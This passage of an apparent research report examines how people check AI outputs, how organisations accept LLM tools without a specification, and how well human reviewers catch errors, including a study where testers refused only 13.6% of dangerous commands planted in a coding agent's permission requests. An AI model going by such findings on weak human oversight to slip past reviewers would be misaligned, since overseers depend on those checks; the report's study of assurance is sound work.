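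- In the survival task, they read the chatbot's answer and then ranked the items on their own, while heavy relyers went back to it for each item.
- When summarising the article, they made small corrections to particular passages, while heavy relyers moved large blocks of text.

These are correlations from a small sample, and the link with pasting is partly automatic, since anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes its errors. The time limit may also have made some people skip checks they would normally do. Still, the behaviours are more informative than a questionnaire because they show whether a person compared the answer with anything else.

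### When an organisation stands behind the answer

People may check an AI's answers less if they think someone has already checked them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and employers offer. It argues that promoting such a chatbot as reliable or already vetted invites users to treat its answers as checked.

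That would be sensible if the organisation had tested the answers, because testing should lower the error rate. But the argument itself is largely untested. Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of these advisers, and none that established whether people examine their answers less closely than ordinary web search results. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured whether people relied on an answer, and far fewer measured whether people doubted or checked it.

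In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, an airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The customer could have checked it against the correct information elsewhere on the airline's website, but few people would think to compare two statements from the same company. The tribunal held the airline responsible.

### Some outputs are much easier to check

The cost of a check and its chance of finding an error both depend on the kind of output.

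| Output | A fairly cheap check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Run it with tests | Untested cases, security flaws, a misunderstood request |
| Citation | Open the source | A real source that doesn't support the claim |
| Summary | Look up a few statements in the original | Errors in other statements, and anything left out |
| Long-term advice | Check the facts and sums behind it | Whether the advice will turn out well |

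Code is easier to recheck than many other outputs because programmers can rerun the same tests with almost no effort. This matters when a model gives different answers to the same request, because reading and approving one version of a program is weak evidence about the next. Other users can avoid repeated checking by keeping an output they have already checked. Someone who needs the same spreadsheet formula every month is better off saving one that works than asking for a new one.

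Checking whether a cited work exists is also cheap. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), simple rule-based programs can do it for a fraction of a cent per citation, while a language model costs about a hundred times as much. Checking whether the work supports the claim takes longer because somebody has to read it.

People often skip even an easy check. Most participants in the Theta experiment, described in the previous section, never opened a source. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. A lawyer who cites invented authorities can lose far more than the minutes needed to look them up, so a lack of benefit from checking can't explain those failures.

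Some answers mention "research" without linking to it, so the reader has to find the research before checking it. Biswas and Lin detected appeals to research, experts or other outside authorities in 31.9% of the answers, but web addresses in only 1.33%. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because about a third of the detected appeals may have been false matches and the saved records can omit links that users saw.

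Automated checks also raise false alarms. Suppose a program flags 90% of invented citations and 10% of real ones. In a list of 1,000 citations of which 20 are invented, it will flag 18 invented ones and 98 real ones, so a person has to clear five or six real citations for each invented one found. If 300 are invented, it will flag 270 of those and only 70 real ones. *HALLMARK* concludes that checking citations with a language model is worthwhile mainly where errors are common or where a person reviews the flags afterwards.

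Summaries are hard to check because a full check means reading the original, which the user wanted to avoid. At 240 words a minute, a 700-word article takes about three minutes to read, but a 30,000-word report takes about two hours. Looking up a few of the summary's statements in the original is much faster. If one of 20 statements is wrong, checking five at random will find it 25% of the time. Even checking all 20 will not reveal that the summary left out an important clause, because the reader can look up only what the summary includes.

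A long argument can be broken into smaller claims in the same way, but extra checks also cause more right answers to fail. Suppose a single check passes a wrong argument half the time and a right one 95% of the time. If a user accepts an argument only when it passes five independent checks, about 3% of wrong arguments ($0.5^5$) and 77% of right ones ($0.95^5$) will get through. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) shows mathematically that several small checks can work better than one check of the whole for the same total effort, provided each is easy enough to do properly. Nobody has measured how reliably people carry out such checks.

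Advice about a pension or a career is the hardest to check, because the result may come decades later. Even then, one result is weak evidence, since good advice can turn out badly. Even a poor check may be worthwhile because so much is at stake. If 5% of outputs are wrong and each error causes a loss equivalent to 100 hours, a check that finds one error in ten is worth up to half an hour. The user can also reduce the possible loss, for example by choosing an option that is easy to reverse.

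When checking takes a lot of effort and errors are common, it may be better not to use the model at all. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) draws on interviews with regular users to argue that a model saves time only if prompting, checking and repairing together take less time than the old way. One interviewee stopped using language models to find research papers because the results kept including papers that didn't exist, and sorting the real ones from the fake ones took at least as long as finding real ones directly.

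### Designs that make people check

Product designers can make checking easier, or they can use cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people so that they have to think before they can continue. The idea came from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing in decisions about nutrition, using incorrect AI suggestions. According to a summary in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

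Ghosh and colleagues tested two such designs on AI-assisted writing with 214 people. For each of five tasks, an AI produced a plan and a draft based on it. In three of the tasks, the researchers put one error into the plan, such as a missing step, and carried it through to the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked to proceed.

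Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing the mental effort people reported. Doing both exercises brought no further benefit and may have been worse. However, participants thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful, so a company that asked its users which of the two to adopt would probably pick the less effective one. People may also just have become more critical of every draft, good or bad.

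Forcing has a cost on every output, including the good ones. Suppose an exercise takes 30 seconds and raises the share of errors a person finds from 20% to 50%, and an unnoticed error costs two hours. The exercise pays for itself only if the error rate is above

$$\frac{0.5}{0.3 \times 120} \approx 1.4\%$$

A designer could use the exercise only for outputs where an error would have serious consequences, or drop it as the model improves. Liu and colleagues propose interrupting people only when their behaviour suggests over-reliance, for example by highlighting names and numbers after someone has pasted several passages. They have not tested this and say they have too little data to build a reliable detector.

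### Designs that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave a different account of over-reliance, in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In their maze-solving experiments, explanations could reduce over-reliance, depending on how much effort they saved. Fok and Weld (2023) argued that explanations help only when they let a person verify the answer. People can check a route drawn through a maze by seeing whether it crosses a wall, but when an explanation supports an unfamiliar fact with further claims, they have to check those claims too.

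This account fits the results in the previous section, where explanations helped most when readers had a passage to check them against. But making outputs easier to check doesn't guarantee that people will check them more often, as the unopened sources show.

Extra detail can replace some outside checks. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people answers to eight medical questions, along with links and a web search box. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw each answer divided into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score. This group searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for people who saw no scores, and clicked fewer links.

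People with the detailed scores searched less, but they aimed their searches better. They searched on about 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right, while people without scores showed no significant difference. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups (64.6% with the scores and 65.7% without), so people with the scores lost little accuracy by searching less and relying more on the AI. They didn't save time, perhaps because they spent it studying the scores.

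Other designs take more time without improving people's judgement. Leaving out the final answer had this effect in the jar-estimating task in the previous section.

Telling people where a model tends to fail might be an easier way to help them decide what to check. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues in which this information helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. But they also report that a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change whether medical students took its diagnostic advice.

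User satisfaction is a poor guide to which of these designs work. Blanchard and colleagues describe another experiment, by Spatharioti and colleagues (2025), in which people chose cars using either a language model or a traditional search engine. People found the language model more satisfying to use even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

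## How can an organisation accept a system it cannot test against a specification?

An organisation can accept a system it can't test against a specification by restricting it to a particular job, measuring how often it does that job acceptably, and adding outside checks for the remaining errors. The measurements apply only to that version of the system and that kind of work. They may be enough to justify using it to summarise contracts, but they can't show that rare, serious failures won't happen.

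### The step where acceptance testing breaks

In ordinary acceptance testing, the buyer writes down what the software must do. A tester turns each requirement into an input and an expected output, runs the program, and records a pass or a fail. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the example of a function that identifies leap years. A leap year must be divisible by 4, and if it is divisible by 100, it must also be divisible by 400. If a tester enters 1900 and the function returns "false", the tester knows the answer is right because 1900 is divisible by 100 but not by 400.

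In software engineering, a test oracle is whatever determines whether an output passes or fails. For the leap-year function, the oracle is the rule that defines leap years. When a language model summarises a 30-page contract, no rule determines whether the summary passes. This is called the oracle problem. It is older than language models, and it would remain even if the model returned the same summary every time.

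*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers normally argue that a critical system is dependable. They show that its requirements would prevent the harms they have identified, that the specification meets those requirements, that the finished program meets the specification, and that any extra code does no harm. Without a specification, engineers lose the second and third steps of this argument as well as the oracle.

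### What a verdict can rest on instead

Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model helped decide whether software behaved correctly, either by writing the oracle or by acting as one. They sorted the oracles by what someone would cite to defend a verdict.

| What the verdict rests on | How it would support "false" for 1900 | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A written description of intended behaviour | The leap-year rule excludes 1900 | 35 |
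| The program's current code or existing tests | The code returns "false" today | 17 |
| The language model's own knowledge | The model recalls that 1900 was not a leap year | 17 |
| Criteria from a person | A reviewer accepts the answer | 7 |
| A separate program | Another calendar program agrees | 5 |
| An earlier version | The last release also returned "false" | 2 |
| No crash or malformed output | The function returned an answer of the right type | 0 |

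In 42 of the 83 studies, the oracle needed no specification, so it can be used on everyday software, which rarely has one. But a verdict that rests only on what the model learned in training can be wrong without any sign of it. For example, a model that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year will fail a program that handles the date correctly and pass one that makes the same mistake.

Researchers reported oracles too lenient to catch faults in 38 of these studies and oracles that rejected correct behaviour in 11. Only 13 studies planted faults to test the oracle. An organisation could test its own grader the same way, by putting known errors into 50 good summaries and counting how many the grader catches.

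The review covers language models that test other software and excludes tests of language models themselves, so its counts don't describe how organisations test chatbots. The classification still applies, because anyone who approves a chatbot's answer also needs a basis for that verdict. Mughal and Bilal ranked the sources by how defensible a verdict based on them would be, and did not measure which sources produce the fewest errors.

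### Substitutes for a specification

The most direct substitute for testing against a specification is a pass rate on representative tasks. It lets users predict how often the system will be right on similar work, but not which answers will be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby require testers to draw the tasks at random from the mix users will send, run enough tests, and use a correct oracle to judge the outputs. The future must also resemble the past. They say typical AI benchmarks don't meet these conditions.

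Because outputs vary, testers also need to run each task several times and decide how to combine the results. Dobslaw and colleagues call a rule for combining them an aggregated oracle. A strict requirement, such as following a file format, should pass only if every run meets it, while a softer one, such as politeness, could pass if most runs do. The three popular open-source testing tools they examined could not combine the results of repeated runs on the same input.

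Testers can sometimes check a relation between two outputs without knowing what either output should be. Engineers call this metamorphic testing. Suppose a tester changes only the supplier's name in a contract, from Harlow to Benson. The termination date in the system's summary of the contract should stay the same. If the date changes, at least one summary is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar check for bias, in which a system repeats a decision with the person's race or gender changed.

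A language model can break such a relation by chance, so the tester also needs to measure how often the output changes when the input stays the same. If a loan decision changes in 4% of repeats of an identical application and in 5% of repeats with the applicant's gender changed, gender may have had little or no effect. When a system passes these tests, changes that shouldn't matter predictably have little effect on its output. The system may still be consistently wrong, because two summaries can satisfy the relation even if both omit the termination clause.

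Human graders can judge qualities that no simple rule captures, but they are slow and may disagree with one another. A model can grade thousands of outputs, but the basis for its verdicts can vary. It might compare a summary with the contract and a written list of required points. If it only decides whether the summary seems good, it relies on its own knowledge and may share the mistakes of the model it is grading.

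Model graders also vary. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) reports that when a model scored one image of a lecture board 5,000 times, the average settled after about 50 scores. The spread of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of scores, so an average of 50 varies about a seventh as much as a single score. But averaging can't correct a grader that regularly overlooks omissions.

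An organisation can also limit what the system is used for. A product that gives medical advice doesn't need to explain how to make chemical weapons, so its developers can block such requests and remove that hazard. Limits on permitted use also help users understand what the system is for and what evidence applies to it. These limits don't address errors within the permitted work, and they fail if people use the system for something else.

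Some jobs have outputs that conventional software can check. If an AI system proposes a delivery schedule, a program can confirm that no driver is assigned to two places at once, however the system produced the schedule. Users can then rely on every accepted schedule to satisfy the checker's rules, but not for anything those rules omit, such as whether a customer will be at home. For contract summaries, a program could require a quotation from the contract for each statement and confirm that the quoted words appear there, but it would not detect a clause that the summary left out.

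The broadest substitutes for a specification are documents in which developers describe how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They help users predict general tendencies, such as how a model should respond to a harmful request. An older version of Anthropic's constitution, quoted by Bloomfield and Rushby, included the instruction to "choose the one that's less harmful". A tester can't use that instruction to decide whether a contract summary is complete. The instruction is also meant for training, so the model may not always follow it.

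System cards are reports that developers publish about a model's tests and known risks. A buyer can use them to compare models roughly on those tests, but they do not cover the buyer's own prompts, documents and staff. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want organisations to supplement such reports with assurance cases for the whole system in its actual setting.

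### A summarising tool that scores 96%

Suppose a company is considering a tool that summarises supplier contracts. Its testers draw 500 contracts at random from last year's files, run each one once, and give the summaries to an experienced contract manager. She passes 480 of them, or 96%. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval gives

$$0.96 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{500}} \approx 0.96 \pm 0.017$$

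Wilson's method, which is more accurate for scores near 100%, gives a range of 93.9% to 97.4%. If the company handles 1,000 similar contracts a month, it should expect between 26 and 61 bad summaries a month on average. If the company had decided in advance to require 95%, the tool's score would pass, but the tool's true accuracy might still be below 95%. With the same score, the testers would need more than 1,800 contracts to bring the whole range above 95%.

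The score also depends on which run the testers record. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) reports 32 runs of one model, Gemma3 27B, on the same set of science questions. The scores averaged 29.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.77 percentage points. Results on individual tasks can vary more than the total. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tested how well ten models operated particle-physics software, with each model attempting the same tasks five times. No model's total varied by more than three tasks, but in 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task, the model passed in some runs and failed in others.

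Suppose the contract tool always summarises 450 of the 500 contracts acceptably and has a 60% chance of doing so on each of the other 50. A single run would then produce 480 acceptable summaries on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, or 0.7 percentage points. If the testers run the tool on all 500 contracts five times, the score depends on how they combine the runs.

| How the testers combine five runs | Expected passes out of 500 | Score |
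|---|---|---|
| Average the five scores | 480 | 96% |
| Pass a contract if most of its summaries pass | 484 | 97% |
| Pass a contract only if all five summaries pass | 454 | 91% |

The average is the best prediction of what staff will get if they ask for one summary and use it. The strictest rule is more useful for finding which contracts the tool handles dependably.

Repeating the test is no replacement for testing more contracts. If $n$ is the number of contracts and $m$ the number of runs of each, the margin of error is about

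$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{B + W/m}{n}}$$

where $B$ measures how much the chance of a good summary differs between contracts and $W$ measures how much the results for a given contract vary from run to run. In this example, $B$ is 0.0144 and $W$ is 0.024. Five runs reduce the margin from 1.7 points to 1.2, but no number of runs will bring it below about 1.1. If the tool always failed on the same 20 contracts, repeating the test would not reduce the margin at all.

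Neither calculation allows for mistakes by the contract manager. If she passed every good summary but missed half of the bad ones, the 20 she rejected would be half of about 40 bad summaries. The tool's real score would then be 92%, below the bottom of the confidence interval. The company would therefore learn more from having some of her verdicts checked independently than from another run.

The overall score can also hide differences between kinds of contract:

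| Contracts | Tested | Passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40 pages | 440 | 432 | 98% |
| Over 40 pages | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| All | 500 | 480 | 96% |

A department where half the contracts are long should expect a score of about 89%. This estimate is uncertain because the test included only 60 long contracts, and the interval for their score runs from 68% to 88%. The company might reasonably accept the tool for contracts of up to 40 pages, where a bad summary would cause a delay rather than a lawsuit, and test more long contracts before deciding about the rest.

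Then the provider updates the model. Dobslaw and colleagues treat any change of model, settings or prompt as creating a new system to test, so the earlier 96% no longer applies to the updated tool. The testers run the 500 contracts again, and the new version passes 485. Thirteen contracts went from fail to pass, and eight went from pass to fail.

That apparent small improvement could be due to chance, because two runs of the old version would have differed on about 24 contracts ($50 \times 2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$), more than the 21 that changed after the update. To find out whether the update made a difference, the company needs several runs of both versions. It should run the old version soon, because the provider may withdraw it.

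### Whether to build the case on the model or on what surrounds it

The contract tool is fairly easy to accept because it does one job and most of its errors do little harm. Researchers disagree about how to accept a system that can do many jobs, or one whose errors could be disastrous.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can assure a general-purpose model by itself, because the harm it could do depends on how people use it. Once the model has a specific function, engineers can list the possible harms, decide how rare each must be and build protection around the model. Bloomfield and Rushby want to trust the model as little as possible and rely more on simpler components outside it that check its outputs.

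Testing can support only limited claims about reliability. If engineers know only that a system has run for $n$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $n$ hours without failing is about 50%. Commercial aircraft must have fewer than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and it would take around 115,000 years of testing alone to support a claim that an aircraft meets this requirement.

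Aircraft engineers can rely on far less testing because they know how the system works. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers who are already 95% confident that a design contains no faults can use $n$ hours without a failure to support a claim about the next $10n$ hours. Nobody understands the internals of a language model well enough to have that prior confidence, so the same test results support a much weaker claim.

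They also use an example from the safety researcher Koopman to show why a good record may not reveal serious failures. One system has 100 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen nearly all of the first system's faults and can fix them, but they will have seen only about 1% of the second system's. Bloomfield and Rushby think language models resemble the second system, so fixing the faults that people find will leave most of the serious ones in place.

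For this reason, they have little confidence in safeguards inside the model, which depend on the model's interpretation of the situation and may fail along with it. They fear that as models improve, developers will trust them more and remove outside checks. In their 2025 paper, they urge developers to stop pursuing "Safe AI" and instead engineer systems that use AI safely.

Finding a good enough guard is difficult. A conventional program can check a schedule, but checking whether a summary captures the important parts of a contract usually takes another AI system or a person. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard that relies on AI can provide only modest assurance, and they have doubts about human reviewers too. They also acknowledge that correctness is hard to specify or check for general assistants that write, research and program. Their approach is therefore strongest where a conventional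 program can do the checking.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, try to adapt safety cases to the AI systems that organisations already use. A safety case is a type of assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers writing a traditional safety case assume that they know what the system can do and can freeze it after approval. But developers discover many of a language model's abilities after training, and an organisation that rents a model doesn't control its updates.

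Drawing on 112 earlier studies, Lee and colleagues set out four reusable patterns of argument:

- When testing uncovers a new ability or hazard, the organisation explains it, adds a safeguard, tests again and updates the case.
- When nobody knows the right answers, the organisation argues that the new system is no less safe than the people or software it would replace.
- After an update, the organisation compares the new version with the old one and keeps monitoring it, with a way to go back if the results get worse.
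- When there are several numerical limits on risk, the organisation justifies each limit and explains which takes priority if they conflict.

They applied the second pattern to a pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers of government tenders. Tenders have no definitively correct scores, so the researchers compared how consistent each pair of reviewers was on 200 synthetic cases. Human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and human-AI pairs 2.8%. The limit was 5%, so the researchers concluded that the new process was no worse.

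That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. If the percentages count tenders, the two results differ by less than one tender in 200, and the 95% interval for the AI pairs is about 1% to 6%, which extends past the limit. The limit was also lenient, since a pair that was inconsistent 4.9% of the time would have passed despite being inconsistent over 60% more often than the human pairs. Consistency is also a poor measure of fairness or accuracy, because two reviewers who both favour well-known suppliers will agree very often.

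Comparing the AI with human reviewers can still show whether it would improve on them, which Bloomfield and Rushby's approach can miss. A government that rejects the AI will go back to those reviewers, whom nobody has formally shown to be accurate either. If the AI would make a bad process slightly better, requiring proof that it is dependable could leave suppliers worse off.

A longer argument doesn't necessarily provide more confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that an AI system posed no unacceptable risk of helping with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, readers needed to be about 99.3% confident in each component, assuming the components were independent ($0.993^7 \approx 0.95$). If they were only 95% confident in each,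 their confidence in the conclusion would be about 70%. Barrett and colleagues add that developers of the most advanced AI, unlike makers of cars or aircraft software, have no standard for how much assurance is enough.

Both approaches use assurance cases and outside controls, but they differ over how much the model's observed behaviour should count. For frequent, recoverable errors, such as incomplete summaries, a few hundred well-chosen tests can measure the error rate, and a comparison with the existing process is a sensible basis for a decision. For failures that must almost never happen, Bloomfield and Rushby have the better argument. A few hundred tests will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million uses, and repeating them after every update keeps the evidence current without making such a failure much easier to find.

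### What the acceptance evidence tells new users

When a company introduces a tool, staff have not yet seen how it performs, so the acceptance results are often the best information they have. How the company presents those results will affect whom the tool helps. If the company describes the contract tool as "96% accurate", staff have no reason to expect a different accuracy on long contracts. If the company says only that it has approved the tool, staff may assume that someone has already checked the tool's answers.

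Suppose checking a summary takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error wastes two hours. The value of a check then depends on the error rate the user expects.

| What the user is told | Expected error rate | Average time a check saves | Worth five minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% accurate overall | 4% | 3.8 minutes | No |
| 98% accurate up to 40 pages | 1.8% | 1.7 minutes | No |
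| 80% accurate over 40 pages | 20% | 19 minutes | Yes |

Someone who knows only the overall figure will sensibly decide not to check anything, including the long contracts, where a check is worth nearly four times what it costs. They may be slow to learn from experience that this is a mistake. If one in five summaries of long contracts is bad and a user notices half of the bad ones, there is a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) that they will notice none in their first five long contracts.

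A system card or a high benchmark score can mislead users in the same way if they assume that a model good at one task is good at others. The company's own results are a better guide because they cover the work its staff will give the tool.

People seem to benefit more from knowing specific weak spots than from a general warning, so the company could display both accuracy figures beside each summary, with the test date and model version. When the version changes, users would know that the figures, and their own experience with the tool, may no longer apply.

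## How far can assurance depend on people reviewing the outputs?

An organisation can rely on human review as a safeguard only to the extent that it has measured how many errors its reviewers catch. People review well when they see few outputs, have time for each one and can check it against a source other than the system. They catch few of the bad outputs when they have to approve a long stream of them and nearly all are fine.

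Many assurance cases still treat a human reviewer as a safeguard. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) points out that when organisations partly automated critical tasks such as diagnosis and driving, they assumed human oversight would keep the risk down, and often designed the system to depend on that oversight. The assumption is especially tempting with language models, because a reviewer's judgement seems to make up for the lack of a specification.

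### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned this assumption in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automated these systems because they considered human operators unreliable. They then left the operators with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, including watching the automation for faults.

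People are bad at that kind of watching. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

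Operators also lose the skills they need to take over. Someone who has only watched a plant for years may handle it like a beginner, but will have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators wouldn't have those skills. The same could happen at a law firm whose junior staff review drafts but never write any.

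She thought it a more serious irony that engineers install a computer because it can do the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working. The operator can't check every decision in time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, which is a poor basis for accepting them if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions in the first place.

This applies only partly to language models. Many organisations use them because they are fast and cheap, so an expert reviewer may well reach a better answer than the model if she has enough time. But a plant's computer at least followed written rules, whereas a language model has none for what makes a good answer, so its reviewer has to judge every time whether the output is acceptable.

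Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little practice at stepping in.

### Complacency and automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the later experiments. Complacency means detecting fewer faults when monitoring an automated system than when doing the job by hand. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

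Complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do for most people who review a model's outputs at work. Both problems affect experts as well as novices, and practice and training don't easily cure them. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated warning to shut down an engine shut it down, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would not. Asking reviewers how they would respond to a bad output therefore can't replace testing them with one.

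People are much less complacent when a system's reliability changes over time. A language model's reliability varies from task to task, but this can keep reviewers alert only if they notice it, and many of the model's errors look just like its right answers.

### What a reviewer adds to a safety claim

If a system makes serious errors at a rate $p$ and a reviewer catches a share $d$ of them, the rate of errors that get through is

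$$p \times (1-d)$$

Suppose the system makes a serious error once in 1,000 outputs.

| Share of serious errors the reviewer catches | Serious errors that get through |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 13.6% | about 1 in 1,160 |
| 5% | about 1 in 1,050 |

A reviewer who catches 90% of serious errors reduces their rate tenfold, while one who catches 13.6% reduces it only slightly. To reduce the rate from one in a thousand to one in a million, a reviewer would have to catch 99.9% of them.

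The review time per caught error also depends heavily on the catch rate. At one minute per output, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors spends about 18.5 hours per catch, and one who catches 13.6% spends more than 120 hours. By the checking rule described earlier, the second reviewer is worth paying for only if a serious error costs more than three weeks of a reviewer's work. At this speed, a reviewer would also see an error in only about 3% of half-hour periods, which is close to the conditions in Bainbridge's vigilance experiments. Reading a document is more active than watching a dial, though, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly.

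Reviewers can also make things worse by replacing good outputs with bad ones. If a reviewer does this to a share $r$ of the good outputs, the final error rate is

$$p(1-d) + (1-p)\,r$$

When one output in 1,000 has a serious error, even a reviewer who catches 90% of these errors does more harm than good if he spoils more than about one in 1,100 good outputs. This matters less when wrongly rejecting a good output only causes a delay.

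### Why the missed errors are the plausible ones

A reviewer's catch rate depends on what kinds of errors the system makes, so a rate measured on one set of errors may not hold for another. A reviewer can easily spot a summary that names the wrong company, but may miss one that leaves out a termination clause, because it can still read well.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 serious errors in a million outputs, and half of the errors are obvious and half are plausible. Each reviewer catches 95% of the obvious errors and 5% of the plausible ones, which is 50% of all the errors.

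| Kind of error | Made by the system | Missed by one reviewer | Missed by two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 500 | 25 | 1 |
| Plausible | 500 | 475 | 451 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 452 |

The second reviewer catches fewer than 50 of the 500 errors that the first one missed, because nearly all of them are plausible, so more than 450 get through. Treating the reviewers as independent and multiplying their miss rates would give only 250. Even the figure of 450 is optimistic, since it assumes that neither reviewer relaxes because the other is there. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as in individuals.

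If the developers then eliminate all the obvious errors, the system makes half as many serious errors as before, but the number that get past one reviewer falls only from 500 to 475. An organisation that still assumed a 50% catch rate would expect 250. Improving the model can therefore make a previously measured catch rate too high, even if the reviewers are as careful as ever.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

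Some of the most direct evidence on reviewers comes from Claude Code, the coding agent discussed earlier. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take a single action. They rejected 39% of the plans it presented.

Neither figure measures how well people review. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. A plan also contains more to object to than a single command does. If users had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, they would reject about 39% of 16-step plans. They may also reject a safe plan because they want something different. People probably read plans more carefully, since there are fewer of them and each matters more, but the two percentages can't establish that.

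Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, and they did not know which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Bainbridge's account would predict this decline, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

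Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making an automated check the default in place of these requests, so it was arguing for its own product. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose company's database was at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for any particular workplace, but it is good evidence that a person clicking "approve" may provide very little protection. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to systems in live use.

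Some users had also stopped reviewing individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, so a safety argument based on someone reading each request would have been wrong about those sessions.

### Physicians given faulty advice

Even physicians, who know far more about their subject than most people who review a chatbot's answers, follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI outputs critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

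The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with faulty advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the entire loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the physicians in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

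The trial had no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the lost benefit of good advice on those three cases with the harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a comparison with no AI. Wrong AI recommendations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate than when they had no recommendations.

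Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
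|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. An organisation that measured them only on those cases would not learn that the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as good as the inexperienced ones at resisting a bad suggestion.

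The people who gain the most from a model may be the least able to review its outputs. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.

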